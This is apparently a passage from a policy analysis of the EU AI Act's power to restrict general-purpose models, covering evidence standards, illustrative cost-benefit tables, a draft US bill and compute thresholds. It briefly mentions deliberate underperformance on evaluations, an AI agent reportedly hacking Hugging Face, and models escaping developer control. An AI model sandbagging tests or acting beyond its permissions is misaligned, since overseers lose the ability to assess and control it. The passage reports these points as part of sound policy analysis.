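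Another argument is that a capability that a model shows in a test may never cause damage. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. They mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. On this view, a language model that finds software flaws should be compared with a person using a fuzzer, and its advantage may be much smaller than a test against unaided people suggests.

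The argument is stronger for biology than for computing. Making a pathogen requires materials and practical skills, whereas an AI agent can do much of the work of attacking a computer network. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that better agents may give attackers an advantage and that there is enough evidence for "urgent action", though they mainly mean better defences and control of agents.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes another part of their view, the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. That dispute matters more for jobs than for misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

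Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations of expected damage like the earlier one for a three-month restriction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think further research can settle some of these questions, as later observations did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032.

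This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents such a number as precise. But a regulator that leaves a model on sale is also judging the chance of disaster, even if it never writes the number down. Waiting for research makes sense only if the results are likely to arrive before the harm, and the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact.

Critics also worry about giving officials too much discretion, because a regulator that can act on any harm it can imagine can block almost any product. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The concern became more concrete in 2026, when the White House vetoed a plan to give more people access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *AI 167 The Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Hashim complained in *Government control of AI has begun* that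 the government "can't keep making it up as it goes along" when it decides who gets access to dangerous capabilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. Article 93 seems to be a milder case by these criteria. A restriction based on foreseen misuse would be precautionary, and it would burden a provider for what criminals might do. But the EU's legislators passed the Act in the ordinary way, and a provider has a right to a hearing and can contest a fine in court. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" is open-ended, though the rule in *Pfizer* against acting on purely hypothetical risks limits it somewhat.

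Restrictions can also reduce competition and leave users worse off. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that limiting powerful models to a few companies would make many products depend on the same model, so a single flaw could affect them all. It compares this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose tools for finding flaws, and fewer outside researchers could study the most capable models.

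These drawbacks are real, but they come mainly from licensing systems and bans on open-weight models. A temporary restriction on one company's model might help its smaller rivals. The EU supervises widely used models partly because of the danger of depending on a single model. The argument is strongest against an open-ended series of restrictions and against a restriction that would keep a model from people who use it for defence.

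Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is to stop harm where people use a model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For pathogens, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter control of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who use no AI. Since restrictions might delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should spend more on such defences, an approach they call resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

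The main difficulty is that some of these defences do not exist yet. The 2026 essay acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that governments have been slow to invest, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. A delay of a few months could be very valuable, but only if defenders used it to repair their systems. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case for a restriction if it could say what defenders would do with the extra time. Some defences also take less work to build into the model once than into every product based on it.

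### Whether the Act leaves room for a harm requirement

The Commission may choose to wait for harm before restricting a model, but legislators would probably have to amend the Act to make it wait, because the definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A court could instead interpret "necessary and appropriate" narrowly and hold that no restriction is necessary until someone has been hurt, but that would be difficult to reconcile with the definition or with the rulings on antibiotics and pesticides.

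A marginal-risk requirement fits the present text better. The Act covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a danger that search engines already create is hardly specific to them. Proportionality supports the same conclusion, because a recall achieves little if users can switch to an equally dangerous free model. A court could reasonably expect the Commission to compare a model with the alternatives, but after *Pfizer* it would be less likely to demand a statistically conclusive trial.

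A breach requirement also has some support from the reading of Article 93 in which a recall is a way to enforce a provider's duties. But the requirement might protect providers less than they would hope, because their duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad.

### A gradual harm and a sudden one

Suppose talking to a model for many hours slightly worsens some users' mental health. The model has 10 million users in the EU, and 10,000 of them would develop a certain illness each year even without using it. The model raises that number by 3%, or 300 people a year. If the number of people seeking treatment fell by 3% for some other reason, the effect would disappear from the statistics. If many of the same people also used three rival models, nobody could easily tell which model was responsible.

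Waiting is more defensible here than for a sudden catastrophe. Each month of delay means about 25 more cases. That is serious, but researchers have time to study the effect, and the Commission can still act later. But if the Commission had to trace harm to one model before acting, it might never be able to act. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with social media, where researchers still dispute the harms and regulators have been slow. They recommend gathering evidence early and requiring companies to be more open.

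The official record of harm may also be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models, and warns that providers may therefore leave some incidents unreported. A strict harm requirement would make underreporting worse, because each report a provider filed could be used to justify restricting its model.

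If someone uses a model to release a pathogen or disable several power grids at once, the sudden disaster may be the first proof of harm, and a restriction imposed afterward can only prevent a repetition. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning for companies' own decisions. It says developers may have to limit deployment before any harm occurs, because some dangers give too little warning and may be irreversible. A company that follows this advice would find it hard to argue that a regulator must always wait for proof of injury, though it could still argue that a regulator needs better evidence than a company does.

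Defenders of waiting can reply that large harms usually follow smaller ones. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents of 2026 support this, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. A regulator could wait for such an incident and still act before a catastrophe. This seems plausible for cyberattacks, which happen often and vary in size, but less so for pathogens, since a failed attempt may go unnoticed and one success could cause a catastrophe. A regulator that restricts a model because a small incident suggests a larger one is already acting on foreseeable harm, although with better evidence than a forecast alone.

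Kapoor and Narayanan also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to predict anything, but only up to the amount the company can pay. If an attack caused €50 billion in damage and the company responsible could pay only €10 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other €40 billion. The company would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the attack, and a regulator that waited for the damage could not recover the difference.

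## The view that the evidence required should rise with the severity of the measure

A regulator can act before harm occurs without restricting every model that looks dangerous. With weak evidence, it could ask questions and test the model. With stronger evidence, it could require better safeguards or a staged release, in which a company gives the model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. It would seek a withdrawal only with the strongest evidence.

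The main reason for this approach is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If the AI Office tests a harmless model, the provider loses some staff time, and the Office learns about the model. If the Commission has the same model withdrawn, the provider loses its sales, and customers lose a product they may have built a business on.

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. A regulator that may not act until the evidence is good cannot do much to speed up its production. Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of calls for evidence, but also accept that a rule limiting what companies may do needs more justification than a rule requiring them to test and report. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the later, more restrictive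 steps.

The Act follows this pattern only in part, because it sets an evidence test for requests to reduce a risk but not for a recall. Even so, the Commission seems to see its powers as graded. In the remarks that Cornelißen reports, Regnier mentioned evaluation and mitigation before restriction.

Christoph proposes an order in which the AI Office might use its powers. It would start by sending information requests to every signatory of the Code, so that a request would be routine and not a sign of suspicion, and then use structured dialogues early to obtain binding commitments. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law starting to apply to the largest platforms, and platforms began to take the law more seriously even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph does not suggest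 how much evidence the Commission should have before moving from one step to the next.

The AI Office would also need to know how good a provider's evidence is. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind such evidence, including what a provider means by "safe", what it counts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Providers could still decide as they liked, but they would have to make those decisions public. This seems useful, because "we found no dangerous capability" is much weaker evidence after two days of testing than after eight weeks.

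### Capability thresholds agreed in advance

People argue more stubbornly about how much evidence is enough shortly before a launch. One remedy is to agree beforehand that if a model shows a certain capability, its provider will take a certain measure, which policy researchers often call an if-then commitment. The risk tiers in the Code of Practice are a version of this, but each company defines its own tiers.

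A common set of thresholds would treat competitors alike. For the risk that a model helps novices make a pathogen, the AI Office might publish rules like these, after consulting the Scientific Panel and the providers (the numbers are illustrative):

- If a small trial suggests that the model raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points or more over search engines, the provider must run a larger trial.
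- If the larger trial confirms an increase of at least 10 points, the provider must add a filter that independent testers cannot get around in 100 hours of work.
- If the testers do get around it, only vetted users may have access until the provider has repaired it.
- If repeated repairs fail and vetted users leak dangerous material, the Commission will request a withdrawal.

With published thresholds, the company in the running example, whose filter failed within a few hours, would have known in January what would follow from that result in August, and could have started work on a second safeguard in the spring. The thresholds would also leave officials less room to act on whichever danger worried them, which should appeal to critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

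### An illustrative decision

The earlier calculation for a three-month restriction also helps to compare measures of different severity. The figures here are invented too. Holding the model back still costs its provider and customers €300 million, but the feared attack would now cause €30 billion in damage. If the hold would remove the harm entirely, it pays for itself when

probability of the attack × €30 billion > €300 million

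which means at any probability above 1%. At 2%, the expected loss from releasing the model is €600 million, twice the cost of the hold. At 0.5% it is €150 million, and the hold costs more than it saves.

A hold may well not prevent all of the harm, because attackers can use a rival's model or wait. If it prevents only a quarter, then at a 2% probability it saves an expected €150 million, which is less than it costs. The probability would have to exceed 4% for the hold to be worthwhile. The Commission would therefore need evidence both that the model is dangerous and that a restriction would work.

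The provider could also take milder measures. Suppose a better filter would cost €15 million and prevent half the damage, while limiting access to vetted users would cost €90 million and prevent three quarters of it. The table gives the net benefit of each measure, which is the expected damage it prevents minus its cost.

| Measure, for three months | At a probability of 0.5% | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
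| Better filter | €60 million | €285 million | €435 million |
| Vetted users only | €22.5 million | €360 million | €585 million |
| Full hold | −€150 million | €300 million | €600 million |

As the probability rises, the best choice changes from the filter to vetted access and then to the full hold. At 2%, the hold is better than doing nothing, but vetted access is better still. Moving from vetted access to a full hold costs another €210 million and removes another €7.5 billion of possible damage, so it is justified only if the probability is above 2.8%. Having a good milder measure available therefore raises the probability needed to justify the hold from 1% to 2.8%. If the milder measures turned out to be useless, the threshold would drop back to 1%.

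This is probably the best argument for scaling evidence to the measure, because it does not depend on special sympathy for providers. But a regulator that aims to keep risk below a fixed level, as the Code does, may reach a different answer. If the highest acceptable expected loss were €100 million, then at 2%, vetted access would leave an expected loss of €150 million, and only the full hold would meet the limit.

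### How a small early incident changes the case for waiting

Suppose the AI Office thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it has a 10% chance of contributing to the attack over the next three months. Otherwise the model is harmless. The overall probability that it contributes is 0.5%, which is too low to justify a full hold, so the provider launches it.

A month later, the police arrest someone who had got past the filter and was following the model's instructions. Nobody was hurt. Suppose a dangerous model would have had a 60% chance of producing an incident like this within a month, and a harmless one 10%, since people sometimes try to follow useless instructions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance that the model is dangerous:

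(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

If the danger over the following three months is otherwise unchanged, the probability of the attack is now 2.4% and the expected loss is €720 million. Taking the model off the market would be worthwhile even if that cost twice as much as holding it back before launch.

A month without incidents would have lowered the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 2.3%. Waiting would have been informative whether or not incidents occurred, but it would have exposed the public to a month of risk, with an expected loss of roughly €50 million.

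That result depends on small incidents usually coming first and somebody noticing them. If a dangerous model had only a 12% chance of producing a visible incident, a month without one would leave the estimate at 4.9%, and a month with one would raise it only to 5.9%. The regulator would run the same risk and learn almost nothing. Pathogens are closer to this case, while cyberattacks probably resemble the first.

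One such incident, involving an OpenAI agent in July 2026, has already entered the European debate. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI described it as a warning about two of the four risks that the Code specifies, presumably cyber offence and loss of control. "We got lucky this time," she said, according to The Next Web. The incident strengthens the case for restrictions aimed at those risks, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

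### What the example leaves out

The example treats the probability as known. Suppose instead that five experts put it at 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median, 0.5%, favours release over a full hold, but the average, 2.55%, favours the hold, almost entirely because of the 10% estimate. There is no neutral way to choose between them. Gasiola and colleagues, writing about the Act's rules for AI systems, describe a similar problem with events that have never happened. Statisticians of one school may estimate the probability of such events as zero because the data contain no cases, while those of another start from a prior belief and arrive at a figure above zero. A cautious regulator may also deliberately use the upper end of the plausible range.

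Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing €30 billion as equal to a certain loss of €300 million. Many people would not, particularly if the €30 billion stood for thousands of deaths. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, because an extreme harm with a low enough probability can end up in the lowest class of risk. Under the "severity-first" approach they find in the Act, a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be, and estimates its probability only if the harm is severe enough. That fits the idea of asking questions early, but it doesn't specify when the regulator should stop asking and act.

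Most of the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in whether the model is released, and liability is limited in practice by what the provider can pay. If that limit were €5 billion, a 2% chance of an attack would give the provider an expected loss of €100 million, and it would probably release the model even though holding it back would be better for society as a whole. The provider and the Commission can therefore reach different conclusions without either making an error in its calculation.

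The largest omission is probably what a provider could learn from a limited release. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being the dangerous kind, so that the overall probability of the attack is 2%. Without further information, a full hold is better than a full release. If a short trial with vetted users could reveal which kind of model it was, the provider would need the hold in only one case out of five, and the expected cost of holding would fall from €300 million to €60 million. The trial would be worth running if it cost less than €240 million, including any harm it caused. A real trial is never this informative. Vetted users can show how often a filter fails in ordinary use, but they are unlikely to try as hard as a determined attacker.

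### Objections from both sides

People who favour early action worry that companies will game the thresholds. A provider could train its model to do badly on a test it knows is coming, or stop testing when the result is just below the line. It could also express the risk in a flattering way. If any single conversation has a one in 100 billion chance of contributing to an attack, a billion conversations over three months carry a risk of about 1%, but the provider could report only the smaller figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of manipulation "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. The AI Office could also keep some of its tests secret and treat a refusal of access as grounds for more suspicion.

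Evidence thresholds may also delay action too long. If the AI Office has to finish each step before it starts the next, a dangerous model may stay on sale for months. This objection seems right about a fixed sequence, but the principle does not require one. If the first test shows that a model can walk a novice through an attack and that its filter does not work, the evidence is already strong, and the Commission has no reason to begin with a letter rather than a stronger measure.

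People who would rather wait for harm are more likely to object to the numbers, and the example partly supports their objection. If vetted access removed 60% of the harm instead of 75%, its net benefit at 2% would fall to €270 million and the full hold would become the best choice, but nobody could tell 60% from 75% in advance. A table like the one above can make a guess look like a measurement, and a court or a minister might give it too much weight. The calculation is still useful for finding which guess matters most. Here it suggests that the AI Office should study how well vetted access works before spending more money on refining the 2% estimate.

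They could add that "mild" measures are not always mild. Vetted access, at €90 million per quarter, would cost €360 million over a year, more than the three-month hold. So the Commission should judge a measure's severity by its cost and duration, and a safeguard without an end date may need better evidence than a short delay.

### A rival standard in a draft US bill

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress in 2026, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would let the government take the most severe measure, blocking a model's release or use, only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill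 to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the draft because it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

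The draft's term for such a danger is "imminent enumerated risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). CFO Dive reports that a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the term "imminent catastrophic risk" and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model on its own written finding.

Article 93 does not require imminence, and the Commission can request a restriction without going to court first. In the illustrative case, a 2.4% chance of €30 billion in damage over three months would justify withdrawing the model on cost grounds. The feared damage is far above the draft's $1 billion, but a US judge could easily find that harm with a 2.4% chance of happening is not imminent. The draft is also stricter than Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, published a few months earlier, which defined a catastrophic risk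 as "foreseeable and material" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a safeguard against abuse but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to the way US courts handle urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas mistakes with the most advanced models may be permanent, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California law. This suggests that legislators who agree on thresholds in advance would benefit from also agreeing on a date to revise them.

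The two positions on blocking differ less if the length of a block can vary. A government might block a model for two weeks on a serious but unproven concern, and then have to persuade a court before extending the order. In the illustrative case, a two-week block would cost around €46 million. If it allowed the provider to remove the danger, it would break even at a probability of about 0.15%.

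## The view that the category picks out the wrong models

Some critics doubt that the AI Office is watching the right models, which all the positions so far assume, and they consider the dispute about evidence secondary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, notes that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. If capability is a poor guide to danger, the AI Office will gather careful evidence about some fairly harmless models and never examine some dangerous ones, whatever standard of proof it applies.

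### Why older models may drop out

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) starts from the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance, where the term comes from. There it is the risk that one failure spreads until the whole system breaks down, as local bank failures did in the 1930s. Even a small bank can start such a collapse if enough others are connected to it. The Act instead ties systemic risk to the abilities of individual models, and only to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

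Much depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" those abilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- If "risk" means a whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly any risk is specific to the leading models, because older ones pose it too.
- If it means a level of risk, the leading models must pose a significantly higher one than the others do.
- If the risk only has to come from abilities that the leading models share with many others, such as writing text, almost any risk qualifies.

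They prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the law supports the reading about levels. On that reading, if an old model and the newest one both raise novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, the danger is not specific to the newest model and so does not count as systemic, however serious it is.

The standard also changes as better models appear, so a model that was once among the most advanced can lose its status even though people still use it and its dangers have not changed. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". The Digital Services Act largely avoids it, because its strictest duties apply to any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced its technology is.

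For now, the problem is smaller in practice than the definition suggests. The presumption still covers a model trained with more than 10^25 operations after other models surpass it. But if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the running example, although that model could provide as much information about pathogens as before. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by applying the higher threshold only to new models.

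Hacker and colleagues want the Act to define systemic risk separately from the list of models that carry extra duties. Legislators could still limit the duties by compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size, for instance to spare small firms, without implying that all other models are harmless.

### Present harms and the Union market

Another complaint is that the category favours speculative catastrophes over harms that people already suffer. Participants in drafting the Code of Practice disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. The Code tells companies to consider rights when they look for risks, but none of the four risks they must always assess is mainly about rights. Hacker and colleagues think this makes it uncertain whether companies will examine discrimination or false information at all.

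An image model can be used to humiliate thousands of people with sexualised fakes and still fall outside the presumption of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues describe how the chatbot Grok produced such images on a large scale on the social network X, without the consent of the people shown, and note that people also make them with image models far from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI looked for image models above the presumption's threshold of 10^25 operations and identified none.

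False statements, or "hallucinations", are a subtler case because total harm depends on how widely a model is used, even if error rates seem to fall as models advance. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. At those rates, if a million people each ask the older model one question a day and 20 million ask the newer one, the older model gives 400,000 false answers a day and the newer one 5.8 million. More polished answers may also be more convincing. A provider could still reply that popularity is not a capability, and Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to including hallucinations. They find it easier to include discrimination and environmental damage.

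Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement of "a significant impact on the Union market", because discrimination by a model may violate many people's dignity but have only a diffuse effect on trade. A narrow reading of the requirement would count only economic effects. They prefer a broader reading, in which EU law has built fundamental rights into the market, and would eventually delete the requirement. A court would probably accept the broader reading, since the definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights.

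The charge that these risks are speculative has weakened since 2025, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, days before the Commission's powers began. But the complaint about neglected rights does not depend on those dangers being imaginary, because a company could take both the dangers and people's rights seriously.

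### ESM3, a protein model outside the category

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that the Act seems to miss for a different reason. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but might also help someone who wants to cause harm.

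Qureshi and colleagues assess that danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing an agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Modest help at several steps might matter because the chances multiply. For example, if an attacker had an independent 50% chance at each step, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8%. Raising four of the steps to 60% would roughly double it, to 1.6%. But if one of the other steps, such as obtaining materials and a laboratory, had only a 1% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 0.03%, even with the four steps at 60%.

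The evidence for the danger is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their judgements on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that their seven steps simplify the practical obstacles. They also cite researchers who think today's biological models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Their case therefore supports making the provider assess the model more strongly than it supports restricting it.

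The Act requires that assessment only if ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and the text is ambiguous about whether it is. The Act does not specify whether a model can have "significant generality" within one field, such as protein biology. One recital suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another recital gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as its typical example. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the legislators probably considered such models.

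The European Commission's guidelines make ESM3 less likely to be included. Their working test requires a model to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission's reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models built only for weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this leaves almost no way to include ESM3. That seems slightly too strong, because the guidelines allow an exception for a model that fails the working test but can still do a wide range of distinct tasks.

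Compute may be a bigger obstacle than Qureshi and colleagues think. They write that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. But by the rule of thumb, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens they report takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The higher figure is a much better fit for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If the lower figure is right, the smallest version, the only one that anyone can download, would fail both parts of the working test.

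If ESM3 were in the category, its provider, EvolutionaryScale, would have to assess whether the model lowers barriers to weapons development and reduce that risk. A typical measure would be to limit who can use the model. EvolutionaryScale already offers the two larger versions only through an API with safety filters, so the duty would matter most for the smaller, free version.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 and then rewrite its guidelines, for example to accept generality within a specialised field. The Commission could do both without new legislation. But a court might resist the designation, because it would have to find that a protein model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated would be legally safer but slower. Export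 controls or the EU's planned biotechnology law could also cover models like ESM3.

### Why training compute is an imperfect proxy

ESM3 is an unusual case. The broader criticism concerns ordinary language models, whose abilities have become harder to judge from the number of training operations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, regards thresholds based on a single measure as a significant departure from the principle that the law should not favour particular technologies.

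Training becomes more efficient over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 can be matched in 2026 with an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10^24. The largest training runs are also growing, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) put their growth at about fourfold a year. At that pace, they would be 64 times larger after three years. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are far behind the leaders, and misses small models that are better than the ones it was written for.

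Companies can also improve a model's answers by giving it more compute when people use it. Reasoning models use this extra compute to write long chains of intermediate steps. If the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 before it answers, it uses about 100 times as much compute on the question, but its training compute remains 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably all took less than 10^25 operations to train.

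Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar gap. Suppose a rival trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and then on 200 billion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. Generating that text and training on it brings the total to about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, although the new model may have learned some of the larger one's most valuable skills. According to the European Commission's answers, the rival does not have to count the 3.6 × 10^25 operations that went into the larger model. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring developers of distilled versions to take the original model's compute into account. That may be right for a company that distils its own model, but the requirement does not seem to apply to a rival that only collects outputs.

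Later modification by another company takes even less compute. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the amount at which the Commission would normally treat the company as a new provider. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions change a model's capabilities quickly and materially with far less than a third of the original compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts that fine-tuning can matter a great deal, but recommends counting only the main training run because regulators could hardly measure a model again after every adjustment.

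### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it thought fell below that threshold but could not rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Nobody outside the companies can give an exact figure. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B this way, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

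The list lends some support to the complaint that the category catches models that pose little risk. It includes Inflection-2 and the original GPT-4, both from 2023 and now far behind the leaders, and three video generators, which could hardly help anyone make a pathogen. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI gives a training-compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on the list, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at that level would exclude both models from Mistral, a French firm, but also GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

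Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not keep the number of covered models low for long, either. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expects the number of models above that level to grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

A provider can already ask the Commission to take a weak model out of the category. DLA Piper warns that this may be difficult, because the provider has to show that unexpected abilities have not appeared and will not appear. The guidelines are somewhat more encouraging, since they accept benchmark results and forecasts as evidence and the Commission will consider how far a model is above the threshold. A model that barely exceeds 10^25 and scores well below the leading models should have a reasonable chance.

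### Proposals for a better test

The Commission planned to brief the member states on a revision in September 2025, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported one. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to one by April 2026. The consolidated text of July 2026 contains neither a new threshold nor additional benchmarks.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research service, recommend regularly reviewing the compute threshold with the help of expert groups. Their study appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In another study in the collection, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring capability directly. Their method uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce many models' scores on varied benchmarks to a few numbers that capture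 most of the differences between the models. Regulators could then compare a new model with the leading ones. The researchers suggest updating the method every six months and guarding against companies that deliberately underperform on the benchmarks.

The research service has also published a proposal to use a model's number of users as an indicator, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes. That would meet part of Hacker and colleagues' objection. Each measure would miss something different:

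| Measure | Can a provider know the result before release? | Does it catch a small but very able reasoning model? | Does it catch an older model that millions still use? | Does it catch ESM3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes, if its training run was large enough | No |
| General benchmark scores close to the leaders' | Partly, from forecasts and early tests | Yes | No | Probably not |
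| Number of users | No, only a forecast | Only if it is popular | Yes | Probably not |

A better test of generality might not cover ESM3 either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises one proposal to test for abilities such as comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning. A protein model such as ESM3 would probably fail that test. A separate rule for biology would be the most natural way to cover such models.

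### Whether designation can correct the errors

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability and risk, a provider can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. No other measure in the table is as useful before a model exists. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Its argument for a first filter is convincing as long as something else catches the filter's mistakes. The Act relies on designation to catch models that the filter misses.

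The Commission has to learn of such a model first. Providers need not notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so it would depend on public benchmarks, news reports, its own requests for information and alerts from the Scientific Panel. The AI Office's small staff makes it easier to miss one.

The threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. The provider of a model above it must show that the model does not belong in the category, while the Commission must show that a model below it does. The Commission lacks one of its best tools for showing this, because the AI Office's power to investigate systemic risks by testing covers only models already in the category. The Office can still test an open-weight model, or one it can use as an ordinary customer, but it may not get a version without safeguards.

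Suppose a company releases the distilled 30-billion-parameter model through an API, and its benchmark scores come close to the leaders'. The Commission could probably designate it based on those scores and its ability to use tools. But the safety duties would start only when the company learned of the decision, and by then the model might have been on sale for months. If the model were only moderately capable on general tests but unusually helpful with one dangerous task, the Commission would find it much harder to show that it was equivalent to the most advanced models.

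Designation can therefore correct some errors, mainly for capable, prominent language models trained with little compute. The Commission has apparently not used this power yet, even after DeepSeek drew attention to such models in 2025. If it overlooks a general-purpose model, it may still be able to request restrictions on that model, because Article 93, read literally, also covers models outside the category. Neither power applies to ESM3 unless the Commission or a court first accepts that a protein model can be general-purpose.

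## Whether the rules reach a model that is still being tested

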